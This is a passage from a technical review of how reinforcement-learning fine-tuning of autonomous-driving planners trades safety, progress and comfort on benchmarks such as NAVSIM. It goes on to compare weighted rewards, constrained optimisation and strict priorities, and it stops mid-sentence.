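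These figures are approximate because a total computed from average sub-scores can differ from the average total, as *PlanWAM* (2026) also notes. Ye, Sun and colleagues add that separate averages of NC, DAC and EP cannot establish that safety gains outweighed the loss of quality. Establishing that requires paired scores for the same trajectories.

The paper describes the final planner as gaining progress while retaining strong safety. This is fair for the Walk stage, which cut the collision rate by almost three quarters compared with the end of Run, but generous when the final planner is compared with the earlier recipe.

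The result also depends on the baseline. The comparison uses the earlier planner's fast mode, but Ye, Zhang and colleagues also report scores for its slower, detailed mode. In version 1, the new recipe still has a higher total than the detailed mode (PDMS of 91.8 against 90.6). In version 2, the detailed mode scores slightly higher on the total (EPDMS of 89.9 against 89.6) and higher on the collision term (NC of 99.1 against 98.6).

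The extra collisions do not appear on the two-stage navhard test. EPDMS rose from 29.3 to 31.3, and NC rose by 0.3 points on the real views and 0.4 on the synthetic ones. Road departures increased from 11.3% to 13.1% of the real views but decreased from 31.7% to 27.9% of the synthetic ones, while TTC improved on the real views and got worse on the synthetic ones. The consistent decline in safety terms on navtest therefore did not carry over to navhard.

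### Choosing a recipe by its total

A team that trains several versions of a policy usually keeps the one with the highest total score. Ye, Sun and colleagues tested several orders and combinations of the two rewards on the same planner, and varied the safety terms in the second stage. The table lists the recipes from lowest to highest PDMS.

| Training recipe | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
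| Run only | 94.8 | 95.1 | 84.8 | 88.8 | 85.7 |
| Run and Walk together | 98.0 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| Walk only | 99.1 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 81.5 | 89.7 |
| Walk, then Run (the earlier recipe) | 98.9 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 83.7 | 90.2 |
| Run, then Walk with DAC, NC and TTC | 98.7 | 97.4 | 96.0 | 86.9 | 91.2 |
| Run, then Walk with DAC only | 98.5 | 97.1 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 91.5 |
| Run, then Walk with DAC and NC | 98.6 | 97.3 | 95.5 | 88.9 | 91.8 |

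The first two recipes are clearly poor, and they have the lowest PDMS. From "Walk only" downwards, PDMS rises with progress (EP) in every row, while the safety scores NC and TTC fall with every row except the last. "Walk only" has the best safety scores in the table but ranks fifth of seven on PDMS. The recipe with the highest PDMS has about 56% more at-fault collisions and 67% more near misses than "Walk only".

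The third row from the bottom and the last row differ only in whether the Walk reward includes TTC. Including it improved all three safety scores and cut near misses by 11%, but EP fell by 2 points and PDMS by 0.6. Ye, Sun and colleagues concluded that TTC makes the planner too conservative and left it out. Judged by PDMS, this was the right decision. It also shows how a score can shape a policy without being its training reward, because the Walk reward has no progress term but the researchers chose its terms using PDMS, which does.

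This does not prove that "Walk only" is the better planner. Its EP of 81.5 is six points below the human drivers', and a car that stops short needlessly can annoy its passengers and get hit from behind, a type of collision that NC does not count.

### Progress losses behind a higher total

The same two-stage recipe had the opposite effect on ReCogDrive, a planner that produces trajectories with a diffusion model. Ye, Sun and colleagues think its original training, which mixes safety and progress in one reward, is biased towards progress. They replaced its ten passes of reinforcement learning with five passes of Run and one of Walk.

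PDMS, the total score, rose from 90.6 to 91.0 even though ego progress (EP) fell from 86.5 to 85.9. Safety improved. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions (NC) rose from 98.1 to 98.6, which means about a quarter fewer such collisions, while near misses fell by 18% and road departures by 9%. In version 2 of the score, the total rose from 82.7 to 83.7, and EP was the only one of the nine terms to fall.

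Both planners ended with an NC of 98.6, which was an improvement for ReCogDrive but a regression for AutoDrive-P³ because their earlier versions balanced safety and progress differently. Whether NC rises or falls therefore depends as much on the policy used for comparison as on the new recipe.

Adversarial training can also improve safety while reducing progress. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) fine-tunes planners against simulated traffic designed to make them fail. A generator proposes 32 paths for a nearby vehicle and learns to favour those that give the planner a low reward. The planner then learns to handle these paths, and the two alternate. Because the generator learns to lower the planner's whole reward, not just to cause collisions, it can also succeed by making the car stall or leave its route.

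The planners train with GRPO. At each replanning step, a rule-based score for each candidate path adds up progress over the next two seconds and subtracts penalties for collisions, leaving the road, harsh motion and any deviation from 10 m/s. The paper reports results for PlanTF, which scores several candidate paths, and SMART, which generates motion step by step.

| Measure | PlanTF before | PlanTF after | SMART before | SMART after |
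|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives with a crash | 35.7% | 26.3% | 39.6% | 30.5% |
| Share of route completed | 62.8% | 67.4% | 58.7% | 63.1% |
| Total reward | 35.85 | 41.98 | 32.66 | 37.85 |

These are true before-and-after comparisons, and the total reward rose by 17% for PlanTF and 16% for SMART. According to the paper, the fine-tuned planners give safety constraints more priority and lose some efficiency. The rise in route completion is consistent with that loss, because a crash can end a drive early, and a planner that drives more slowly and crashes less often can cover more of its route on average. Route completion is therefore a poor test of whether the car has become hesitant. The planners are still far from safe, even in simulation, since more than a quarter of the drives ended in a crash after fine-tuning.

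Shang and colleagues found a smaller loss of progress when they fine-tuned a planner on pairs of trajectories instead of using GRPO. They sampled 1,024 trajectories for each scene and used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy to make a good trajectory more likely and a bad one less likely. At first, they paired the trajectories with the highest and lowest scores, based on PDMS and closeness to the human's path. PDMS rose from 88.8 to 89.3, NC from 97.9 to 98.4 and TTC from 93.6 to 94.6, but EP fell from 84.0 to 83.5.

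### Trades between safety terms

Safety consists of several measurements, and one can improve at the expense of another. Before the fine-tuning stage, Shang and colleagues compared two separate policies that share their planner's architecture. One was trained only to imitate human drivers, and the other was trained only on PDMS.

| Training signal | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
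| Human driving only | 97.6 | 91.2 | 92.9 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| PDMS only | 95.3 | 97.3 | 88.7 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 97.3 | 93.6 | 84.0 | 88.8 |

The version trained on PDMS has nearly twice as many at-fault collisions and 59% more near misses, but its total score is almost five points higher because it makes more progress and leaves the road in 2.7% of scenes rather than 8.8%. NC and DAC are both gates, so a large gain on one can offset a loss on the other.

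Shang and colleagues attribute the collisions to aggressive driving by a planner that ignores what a human would do. Combining imitation with PDMS kept the gain on DAC and gave slightly better NC and TTC than imitation alone. The combined version scored 1.9 points lower on EP than the version trained only on PDMS, but still had the highest total score.

An average over time can hide a trade-off in the same way. On nuScenes, Ye, Zhang and colleagues measured how often the planned path runs into another road user within one, two and three seconds. Reinforcement learning with a reward for the path alone lowered the average collision rate from 0.17% to 0.12%. The rate within three seconds fell from 0.40% to 0.24%, but the rate within one second, which leaves the least time to replan, rose from 0.01% to 0.03%.

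The planning reward in that experiment measured only how close the path was to the human's. Collision rates this low may reflect a handful of scenes. With an added reward for detecting and predicting other road users correctly, the collision rate was lower than with imitation alone at all three horizons, at 0.00%, 0.02% and 0.15%.

### Cases where nearly everything improved

The total score can rise without any single term getting worse. When Tang et al. and Rawal et al. stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation, their planners matched or beat the imitation-trained starting point on every reported term.

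Shang and colleagues got nearly the same result by changing which bad trajectory they used in each pair. The lowest-scoring trajectory is often so obviously bad that the policy learns little from avoiding it. They replaced it with the trajectory closest to the human's path among those with a PDMS below 0.3, so the policy had to learn the difference between a safe plan and a similar-looking dangerous one.

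| Version of the planner | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | Comfort | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 97.9 | 97.3 | 93.6 | 84.0 | 100.0 | 88.8 |
| Worst trajectory as the bad example | 98.4 | 97.5 | 94.6 | 83.5 | 100.0 | 89.3 |
| Dangerous trajectory near the human's path | 98.5 | 98.1 | 94.8 | 84.3 | 99.9 | 90.0 |

At-fault collisions fell by 29% and road departures by 30%, while progress rose slightly. Only comfort declined, by 0.1 points. The training also kept a loss that held the policy close to a mixture of human driving and PDMS, so the choice of pairs probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. But the last two rows both use that loss and differ only in the bad example, and changing it turned a small drop in progress into a small gain.

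Averages can improve even when some scenes get worse. Ma and colleagues continued training a planner from one checkpoint with the original PDMS reward or with an extra reward for progress that depends on staying safe. The best setting of the extra reward raised PDMS by only 0.101 points over the control, and doubling that reward brought the score slightly below the control. In a separate analysis of their planner, they counted the scenes that improved and the scenes that got worse on collisions, road departures and TTC. An average sub-score would be the same whether ten scenes improved and none got worse, or 200 improved and 190 got worse.

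## Can a high score hide an uncomfortable ride?

A planner can give a rougher ride and still gain points on NAVSIM. In version 1, planners hardly ever fail the comfort test, so it rarely registers a change. Version 2 adds a much stricter test, but its weight is small enough that gains on other terms can offset a failure.

### A test that almost every planner passes

In the version 1 comparison by Ye, Sun and colleagues, every planner's comfort score (C) is between 99.3 and 100. The recorded human drivers score 99.9, slightly less than a policy that blindly holds its speed and heading.

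Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, looked for the reasons. The NAVSIM planners they tested failed the comfort term, C, in only 0.14% of evaluations. On navhard, for the human drivers and two versions of the planner DiffusionDrive, even the quantity closest to its comfort limit reached only about a third of that limit on average.

Even bad plans often pass the comfort test (C). In *FlowR2A*, Li and colleagues examined the lowest-scoring candidate that DiffusionDriveV2 generated in each scene. Only 39.3% of these candidates stayed on the road, but 76.0% passed C.

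NAVSIM also scores the simulated drive rather than the plan, and the controller smooths out sudden changes that it cannot follow exactly. Zhu and colleagues compared the plans and simulated drives of a two-billion-parameter version of ReCogDrive, the diffusion planner from the previous section. After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in its plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², while the peak in the simulated drives rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s². Heading jitter, which measures how unevenly a plan changes direction, more than tripled, yet PDMS rose from 86.3 to 90.5.

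In another test, Zhu and colleagues smoothed the positions in DiffusionDriveV2's plans. This removed 70–74% of the heading jitter but changed the average PDMS by less than one point. They also replaced the yes/no comfort test with three graded versions, and DiffusionDriveV2 kept its lead over the original DiffusionDrive under all of them. A graded test can separate drives that a yes/no test scores the same, but it still measures each drive after the controller has smoothed it.

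Measuring comfort from the car's actual motion is defensible, because passengers feel that motion, not the plan. However, the score then depends partly on the controller that carries out the plan. Zhu and colleagues found that some gains from optimisation turned into losses in closed-loop tests when they changed how the simulator carried out the plans.

Driving can also become rougher without crossing a limit. After reinforcement learning, Plan-R1's average peak jerk along the direction of travel rose by 0.14 m/s³ in replayed traffic and 0.21 m/s³ in reactive traffic. Both increases are small compared with NAVSIM's jerk limit of 4.13 m/s³. Plan-R1's comfort score showed no reliable change in replayed traffic and fell by 0.9 points in reactive traffic.

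### ReCogDrive against DiffusionDrive

Extended comfort (EC), which compares successive plans, separates planners that C cannot. The figures below come from Ye, Sun and colleagues.

| | PDMS | C | Lane keeping | HC | EC | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive | 90.6 | 100.0 | 90.8 | 97.7 | 26.8 | 82.7 |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 | 100.0 | 96.9 | 98.4 | 87.7 | 88.2 |
| Human drivers | 94.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 90.1 | 94.5 |

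ReCogDrive leads DiffusionDrive by 2.5 points in version 1 and trails it by 5.5 in version 2. The difference in EC is enough to explain the reversal. If ReCogDrive had DiffusionDrive's EC and nothing else changed, its EPDMS would rise by about 7.2 points to 89.9, which would put it ahead again.

The EPDMS totals depend on the evaluator. *SimWAM* (2026) lists DiffusionDrive at 84.5 instead of 88.2. It also lists TransFuser, an older planner trained by imitation, at 76.7, while Ye, Sun and colleagues give 84.0, although all nine sub-scores are identical. The corrected evaluator, whose results *DriveFine* (2026) marks separately, may account for these differences. DiffusionDrive's EC is 87.7 in both comparisons, so there is no sign that the evaluator affects EC as it affects the total.

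### What lowered ReCogDrive's extended comfort?

*ReCogDrive* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the planner, reports a much higher EC of 86.5, close to DiffusionDrive's. That figure is probably for the planner before reinforcement learning, because it is reported with a DAC of 95.2, and the paper gives a DAC of 95.1 for the imitation-trained version and 97.8 for the fine-tuned one. The later comparison reports the low EC with a DAC of 97.7, close to the fine-tuned version's.

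Other papers have repeated the high EC figure. *CAR-VLA* (2026) lists ReCogDrive in a single row with a PDMS of 89.6, which matches the fine-tuned planner, and an EC of 86.5. A reader would conclude that fine-tuning had not lowered EC.

Zhu and colleagues provide better evidence because they ran imitation-trained and fine-tuned versions of the same planners through the same evaluator. After fine-tuning, EC on navhard's synthetic views fell by 38 points for the smaller ReCogDrive, 53 for the version with eight billion parameters, and 30 for Qwen-Drive. It rose by 4 for NoRD, which chooses from a fixed set of human-derived trajectories. ReCogDrive's drop therefore came with fine-tuning. Its diffusion model alone doesn't explain the drop, since the imitation-trained version also has one, as does DiffusionDrive.

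The reward's share of the drop is harder to determine. PDMS does not penalize inconsistency between plans, but fine-tuning also changes how the planner explores and how closely it stays to human driving. When Li, Xiong and colleagues cut the weight of the imitation loss to a tenth of its usual value, even C fell from 99.8 to 98.3. When Ye, Sun and colleagues changed ReCogDrive's reward schedule, EC rose only from 26.8 to 29.8, but neither of their rewards included EC. None of these experiments adds EC to the reward while keeping everything else the same.

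Reinforcement learning does not always lower EC. The fine-tuned planner in *CAR-VLA* has an EC of 85.8, and *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) reports 89.3 for a TransFuser trained with GRPO.

EC can also be low without reinforcement learning. In *SimScale* (2025), the rule-based PDM-Closed has an EC of 36.0 on navhard's real views and 25.4 on its synthetic ones. *SimScale* also added simulated scenes to the training data of LTF, a planner that predicts a single trajectory. LTF's EPDMS rose from 24.4 to 30.2, but its EC on the synthetic views fell from 70.6 to 42.9.

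*FlowR2A* has an EC of 65.2, which Li and colleagues attribute to the planner scoring each moment independently when it picks the final trajectory. This could affect other planners too. Zhu and colleagues found that in 274 of 450 navhard scenes, several of DiffusionDriveV2's candidates tied for the highest PDMS but differed in heading jitter. When several plans score equally well, a slight change in the camera image may be enough to switch the planner from one to another, because the score doesn't reward staying with the plan it has already begun.

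### How much can discomfort cost?

The weights in the two formulas limit how much discomfort can lower a score. A planner that failed C in every scene would lose at most 16.7 points of PDMS. In EPDMS, a planner would lose at most 12.5 points (2/16) if it failed EC in every scene, and at most 25 if it failed both history comfort (HC) and EC in every scene.

Most declines are smaller and easier to offset. A 10-point drop in EC lowers the average by 1.25 points, and a 4-point rise in ego progress (EP) makes up for it. Safety gains can offset a larger drop. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) trains a planner on scored alternatives to the human's trajectory. With an expanded training set, the planner's EC on navhard's synthetic views fell from 70.6 to 32.3, which lowers the weighted average there by about 4.8 points. But the scores for avoiding at-fault collisions and for time to collision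 rose by 4.7 and 4.1 points on the same views, and EPDMS rose from 50.8 to 56.1.

Few people would object to that trade-off if the collision figures held on real roads. But a different weight could have changed the result. *ResAD* (2025) prints a version of the EPDMS formula in which EC has a weight of 5/22. With that weight, the same drop would lower the average by 8.7 points.

### Collisions avoided at the last moment

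Rough driving can also raise the safety score itself. In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) trained policies in PufferDrive, a simulator that shows traffic from above and uses scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. One policy controls every vehicle in a scene for 9.1 seconds. The reward covers basic goals such as reaching a destination, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The researchers trained each policy with PPO for two billion steps and repeated the training three times.

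Every tenth of a second, the policy chooses one of 91 actions, each combining one of seven accelerations with one of thirteen steering rates. The standard setup doesn't limit how much the action can change between steps, so a car can switch from full braking to full throttle in a single step.

The standard policy collides in only 0.48% of cases, but it breaks the loosest comfort limits in the study, which are based on the extremes of human driving, in well over a quarter of its steps. The worst jerk was about 46 times the limit. Rothenhäusler and colleagues inspected individual drives and found most of these spikes just before sharp turns and narrow gaps, where the policy braked and steered hard at the last moment. They argue that its low collision rate partly reflects what the simulator allows a car to do.

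### Limits that tighten with speed

Rothenhäusler and colleagues then restricted the actions so that the policy could not choose one that broke the limits. The permitted steering depends strongly on speed. At a steady speed $v$, a car with wheelbase $L$ and steering angle $\delta$ has a sideways acceleration of

$$a_{\text{lat}} = \frac{v^2 \tan\delta}{L}$$

At twice the speed, the same steering angle produces four times the sideways acceleration. The limit on jerk also restricts how much this acceleration can change in one step. The table gives an invented example with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres, an acceleration limit of 4 m/s² and a jerk limit of 4 m/s³.

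| Speed | Largest steering angle | Largest change in a tenth of a second, from straight ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 24° | 2.6° |
| 10 m/s | 6.4° | 0.64° |
| 20 m/s | 1.6° | 0.16° |

The simplest way to enforce the limits is clipping, which replaces any excessive command with the nearest permitted one. Suppose the thirteen steering rates range from 60 degrees per second left to 60 degrees per second right, in steps of 10. At 20 m/s, the car in the table may steer at no more than 1.6 degrees per second. Clipping reduces all six left commands and all six right commands to that limit, so the policy can only steer left at that rate, steer right at that rate, or hold the wheel still. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call this grid collapse.

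The adaptive method recalculates the permitted range at every step and spreads all the actions across it. In the example, the thirteen steering rates would be about 0.27 degrees per second apart. Braking also changes the sideways acceleration, so the method checks the steering and acceleration commands together. It samples 17 steering rates, works out which accelerations each one permits, and keeps the largest rectangle of permitted combinations. The middle action repeats the previous command if that is still within the limits.

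The drawback is that the same action can produce a gentle turn at one moment and a sharp one at another. The policy therefore also receives its previous command and the limits of the permitted range as inputs.

### Smoother driving and more collisions

The table shows the results on 10,000 scenarios not used in training. The stricter limits are based on what seated passengers tolerate.

| Limits and method | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road |
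|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 98.74% | 0.48% | 0.25% |
| Human extremes, clipped | 96.77% | 1.68% | 0.80% |
| Human extremes, adaptive | 96.89% | 1.65% | 0.71% |
| Seated passengers, clipped | 92.51% | 2.12% | 1.22% |
| Seated passengers, adaptive | 92.73% | 2.27% | 1.15% |

The adaptive method reduced violations to below 1% according to the abstract, or below 0.01% according to the conclusion. Both figures are far below the unrestricted policy's.

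Rothenhäusler and colleagues say that enforcing the limits reduces performance only slightly, since the share of vehicles that reach their goals falls by about two percentage points. But the collision rate more than triples, from 0.48% to 1.65%. The unrestricted policy probably avoided some of these extra collisions only by driving as no human would. Others may have happened because the restricted policies were harder to train, since they had the same training budget and fewer ways to correct a mistake.

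The results for clipping are not as bad as the description of grid collapse suggests. The two methods have almost the same collision rate with the looser limits, and clipping has a slightly lower rate with the stricter ones. With both sets of limits, the adaptive method leaves the road less often and reaches slightly more goals.

Staying within the limits doesn't guarantee a pleasant ride either. With the looser limits, the adaptive policy spent about 74% of its steps in the range of forward acceleration and braking that the study classes as aggressive. Driving in that range broke no acceleration or braking limit, but it would have made most of the trip unpleasant for a passenger.

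### What do comfort limits stand for?

Rothenhäusler and colleagues took their limits from a 2019 study by Bae and colleagues, which defines three profiles. The strictest is for public transport, where standing passengers can lose their balance. The middle one uses thresholds for seated passengers, and the loosest uses the extremes of observed human driving. The public transport profile restricts braking and acceleration equally, while the two car profiles allow harder braking than acceleration because people tolerate it better.

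NAVSIM's limits also come from human driving, so a planner can pass by driving as people sometimes do, even if passengers dislike the ride. Abrupt acceleration can cause discomfort, and sustained acceleration can cause motion sickness, which a four-second test is too short to reveal. None of the planner comparisons above included passengers' reports of how the ride felt.

*To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) reports a rare comfort measurement from a real vehicle. On a test course, a human driver broke the comfort limits 37.7% of the time. On the same course and day, a diffusion planner with an adapter (a small set of added weights) broke them 47.7% of the time over 107 metres. In simulation, the planner's trajectories had violation rates of only 0.8% without an adapter and 0% with a differently trained one. These rates are lower partly because planned positions are smoother than positions recorded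 from a moving car. One short drive is weak evidence about the planner, but the gap between the simulated and real rates suggests that smooth plans are a poor predictor of the ride in the actual vehicle.

In a second run with the same adapter, the car crept at no more than 0.23 m/s and then stopped. Its violation rate was 0%. The researchers therefore added a progress check that flags such runs as failures.

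### Hard braking and the car behind

Sometimes a rough manoeuvre is the right one. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 24 metres to stop at NAVSIM's braking limit of 4.05 m/s², but only 12 metres at 8 m/s², which is possible on a dry road. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, a car that stays within NAVSIM's limit will hit them at about 30 km/h, even if it brakes immediately.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues acknowledge that comfort limits restrict defensive reactions, but reply that their loosest limits still allow everything a human driver would normally do and that a developer can loosen them further. This is reasonable for everyday driving, but a limit based on typical human extremes may still rule out a rare emergency stop, whereas NAVSIM would allow the stop and deduct points for it.

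Needless hard braking, however, can endanger the traffic behind. Suppose two cars travel at 50 km/h, 10 metres apart, and the front car brakes for no reason. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s². If the front car also brakes at 8 m/s², the car behind hits it, because avoiding a collision would take a gap of about 21 metres. If the front car brakes at 4 m/s², the gap shrinks to about a metre but the cars don't collide.

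The safety scores would miss much of the danger of needless braking. NAVSIM's fault rule excludes crashes in which the car is hit from behind, so the comfort terms are among the few that discourage such braking. PufferDrive counts these crashes, but one policy drives every vehicle, so without limits on braking the car behind can brake as abruptly as the car in front. A human driver following the same car would be much less likely to stop in time.

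## Is a better-weighted reward enough, or are separate constraints needed?

If fine-tuning makes a policy collide more often, engineers can change the weights in the reward, or take safety out of the weighted sum and give it a separate limit or priority. In one direct comparison on NAVSIM, a reward that put safety first kept collisions at their starting level, while training on PDMS raised them. But collisions also rose under the safety-first reward when the researchers left out an earlier training step, so changing the form of the reward is not always enough.

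### The case for a single number

One defence of the scalar reward is Knox and colleagues' point that a policy trained with the right weights would hardly ever accept a collision to gain something else.

A more general argument is that a team ranks two policies when it chooses which one to release, even if it never wrote down a formula. If the team's preferences are consistent, so that preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C, it can put any list of policies in order and number them from worst to best. A team that scores safety and progress separately still has to trade one against the other when it picks a version to release.

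This argument shows that some number can represent the team's ranking, but not that the number is a weighted sum of the sub-scores or that a policy could learn from it.

Simple scalar rewards may also train better. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) reports that PPO failed to optimise a popular sum of driving rewards with larger training batches. The paper's own reward is mainly the share of the route completed, and infractions either reduce it by a factor or end the drive. With this reward, larger batches improved the results.

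Xiaomi EV's *DriveZero* (2026) describes another strong policy with a single reward. The policy, DriveRL, learns from scratch by driving in simulations built from nuPlan recordings, with exact positions and a map as input. On Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, it scored 95.2 in replayed traffic, compared with 93.9 for CaRL and 93.5 for the recorded human driving. The rewards for DriveRL and CaRL both multiply some of their terms, so these results support using one number but not a weighted sum.

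### Compromises that no weights can reach

*Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (Vamplew and colleagues, 2022) replies to *Reward Is Enough* (Silver and colleagues, 2021), which proposed that maximising a reward could account for all of intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues argue for keeping a separate reward for each objective. They also warn that using a single reward carries unacceptable risks of unsafe behaviour, even where it produces capable agents.

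Three invented policies illustrate a more specific limitation of weighted sums. Each has two scores from 0 to 1, one for safety margin and one for progress.

| Policy | Safety | Progress | Sum, 30% safety | Sum, 50% safety | Sum, 70% safety | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Balanced | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Bold | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

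With a weight of $w$ on safety and $1-w$ on progress, the cautious policy scores $0.2+0.8w$ and the bold one scores $1-0.8w$. The higher of these two scores is always at least 0.6, so the balanced policy, which always scores 0.55, never has the highest score under any weights. Yet neither of the other policies beats it on both measures, and many teams would prefer it. On a graph of safety against progress, it lies below the straight line between the other two, and maximising a weighted sum never selects such a point.

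Maximising the product selects the balanced policy, so the limitation applies to weighted sums and not to every scalar. Maximising progress among policies with a safety score of at least 0.5 also selects it.

Mixing the two extreme policies weakens this objection. A car that drives cautiously on half of its trips and boldly on the rest averages 0.6 on both measures, which beats the balanced policy. But the better average doesn't make the bold trips any safer for their passengers.

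It is unclear how often real driving policies fall into such a gap. On a graph of NC against EP, two of the training recipes that Ye, Sun and colleagues compared lie slightly below the line between "Walk only" and the recipe with the highest PDMS. The scores have only one decimal place, so rounding could account for both.

### Changing weights and removing terms

Removing a term from the reward can change a policy drastically. In *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a planner called ZTRS with three versions of its reward. ZTRS chooses from a fixed list of 16,384 four-second trajectories, made by clustering recorded drives. The researchers computed the reward of every trajectory in every training scene beforehand, so each update adjusts the probabilities of the whole list instead of a small sample. Training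 never uses the path the human took in a given scene.

The first version of the reward contains only safety terms, and Li and colleagues count lane keeping as one of them. Later versions add progress, then comfort. The table shows the results on navtest.

| Term | Safety only | Safety and progress | Safety, progress and comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 98.6 | 98.4 | 97.8 |
| DAC | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
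| DDC | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| TLC | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| TTC | 96.3 | 97.8 | 97.0 |
| LK | 96.2 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| EP | 63.3 | 83.8 | 84.1 |
| HC | 79.8 | 96.0 | 98.2 |
| EC | 24.5 | 49.8 | 77.2 |
| EPDMS | 72.0 | 82.4 | 85.3 |

The total score rises by 13.3 points from the first version of the reward to the last, but at-fault collisions increase by 57%, from 1.4% to 2.2% of scenes. Li and colleagues write that the complete reward lets the planner prioritise safety, yet it has the lowest no-at-fault-collision score (NC) of the three versions. The gain in the total is far larger than the 0.2-point difference between two training runs with different random seeds. The change in NC is less certain because Li and colleagues give no sub-scores for the repeated run.

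Adding progress to the reward also improved near misses and history comfort, even though the reward did not yet include comfort. One likely reason is that nothing in the safety-only reward discourages a planner from braking hard whenever it is uncertain.

In another experiment with ZTRS, Li and colleagues subtracted 0.2 from the reward whenever a trajectory failed the extended comfort (EC) test of consistency with the planner's previous choice. In EPDMS, the same failure lowers the score by at most 0.125. Adding the penalty raised EC from 53.8 to 77.2 and lowered EP from 89.3 to 84.1, while NC rose from 97.5 to 97.8 and EPDMS from 84.2 to 85.3. A policy can thus learn more consistent plans from a direct penalty, but here it also made less progress.

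Ma and colleagues had less success with a heavier penalty for safety failures. Their planner, CARE-Drive, first corrects the positions in a planned path and then the headings. They subtracted an extra

$$c = (1-\text{NC}) + (1-\text{DAC})$$

from the reward in one of these two stages, so a crash scored −1 rather than 0 before any other penalty. The counts below are scenes out of 12,146 in which the planner lost at least part of the score.

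| Reward | Scenes with NC below 1 | Scenes with DAC below 1 | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 204 | 497 | 88.84 |
| Extra penalty when correcting positions | 208 | 502 | 88.68 |
| Extra penalty when correcting headings | 201 | 522 | 88.66 |

Neither penalty reduced the combined number of failures. The differences in PDMS are small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign of the improvement one might expect from a heavier safety weight.

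The two planners differ in how often their penalties apply. Without the penalty, ZTRS failed extended comfort in nearly half of the scenes, and its training compares every trajectory on the list. CARE-Drive rarely crashed or left the road, and it compares eight samples per scene. The extra penalty does not change that comparison if all eight samples are safe, because it is zero for each, or if all eight crash, because it lowers their rewards equally. Normalising each term separately has the same limitation.

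Weights also affect planners that only choose between finished plans. Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Driving is a Game*, describe a planner that generates paths by rule, predicts what other drivers will do and ranks each path by

$$R = r_{\text{distance}} + w_p\, r_{\text{progress}} + w_c\, r_{\text{comfort}}$$

The distance term penalizes predicted collisions and passing too close. The planner repeats the ranking several times because the best path for the car depends on how others respond to it. Before any ranking, all paths are equally likely and the planner picks a very conservative one. After ten rounds, its nuPlan score rose from 61.9 to 90.9 and its progress score from 47.0 to 87.1, but its collision score fell from 99.3 to 98.9 and its time-to-collision score from 97.5 to 95.0.

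Those percentages are consistent with 280 scenes, which would mean about one more collision and seven more near misses. Knox and colleagues' defence of trade-offs seems reasonable here, since a car that makes less than half the normal progress is of little use. But the formula can't establish whether one more collision in 280 short drives is acceptable, because it only applies the weights its designers chose.

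### A limit for each measure

In constrained reinforcement learning, engineers set limits instead of weights. The policy maximises one quantity while others stay within bounds:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_k(\pi) \le d_k \ \text{ for every } k$$

Here $J(\pi)$ might be the average progress of policy $\pi$, $C_k(\pi)$ the share of scenes with violation $k$, and $d_k$ the highest share that the engineers accept. A common method gives each limit a multiplier $\lambda_k$ and trains the policy to maximise

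$$J(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k\,\bigl(C_k(\pi) - d_k\bigr)$$

After each batch of scenes, the method adjusts the multipliers:

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(C_k(\pi) - d_k)\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the limit on at-fault collisions is 0.5% of scenes, the policy collides in 1.5%, $\eta$ is 100 and the multiplier is 2. The excess is 0.01, so the multiplier rises to 3, and each collision counts half as much again in the next batch. If the collision rate later drops to 0.3%, the multiplier falls by 0.2 per batch.

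With separate constraints, the policy is still training on a weighted sum at any given moment, but the method finds the weights itself and keeps adjusting them. The engineers work with quantities they can discuss, such as collisions per thousand scenes.

A limit can still allow a regression. If the original policy collides in 0.3% of scenes and the limit is 0.5%, the multiplier shrinks towards zero and the collision rate can rise by two thirds before the limit has any effect. A team that wants no regression has to use the original policy's rates as the limits. It also needs a limit for every measure it cares about, because a measure that appears in neither the limits nor the objective is unprotected.

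A low limit on the collision rate is hard to enforce because collisions are rare. At a true rate of 0.5%, a batch of 1,000 scenes contains five collisions on average, but counts from three to seven are common, so the multiplier changes partly by chance.

The limits also apply to averages. In the example with three policies, a team could require an average safety score of 0.5. A car that drives boldly on 62.5% of its trips and cautiously on the rest meets that limit exactly, and its average progress is 0.70, higher than the balanced policy's 0.55. Training with multipliers tends to produce such mixtures, or to swing between the extremes, because each setting of the multipliers gives a weighted sum.

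ZTRS, CARE-Drive and DriveRL all train on rewards with fixed coefficients, so their sub-scores are not evidence of how well multipliers would enforce a limit in these simulators.

### Strict priorities

A strict priority order has no exchange rates. It compares two drives on the most important rule and looks at the next rule only if they tie. With $v_k(x)$ as the extent to which drive $x$ violates rule $k$, drive $x$ is better than drive $y$ if there is a rule $k$ such that

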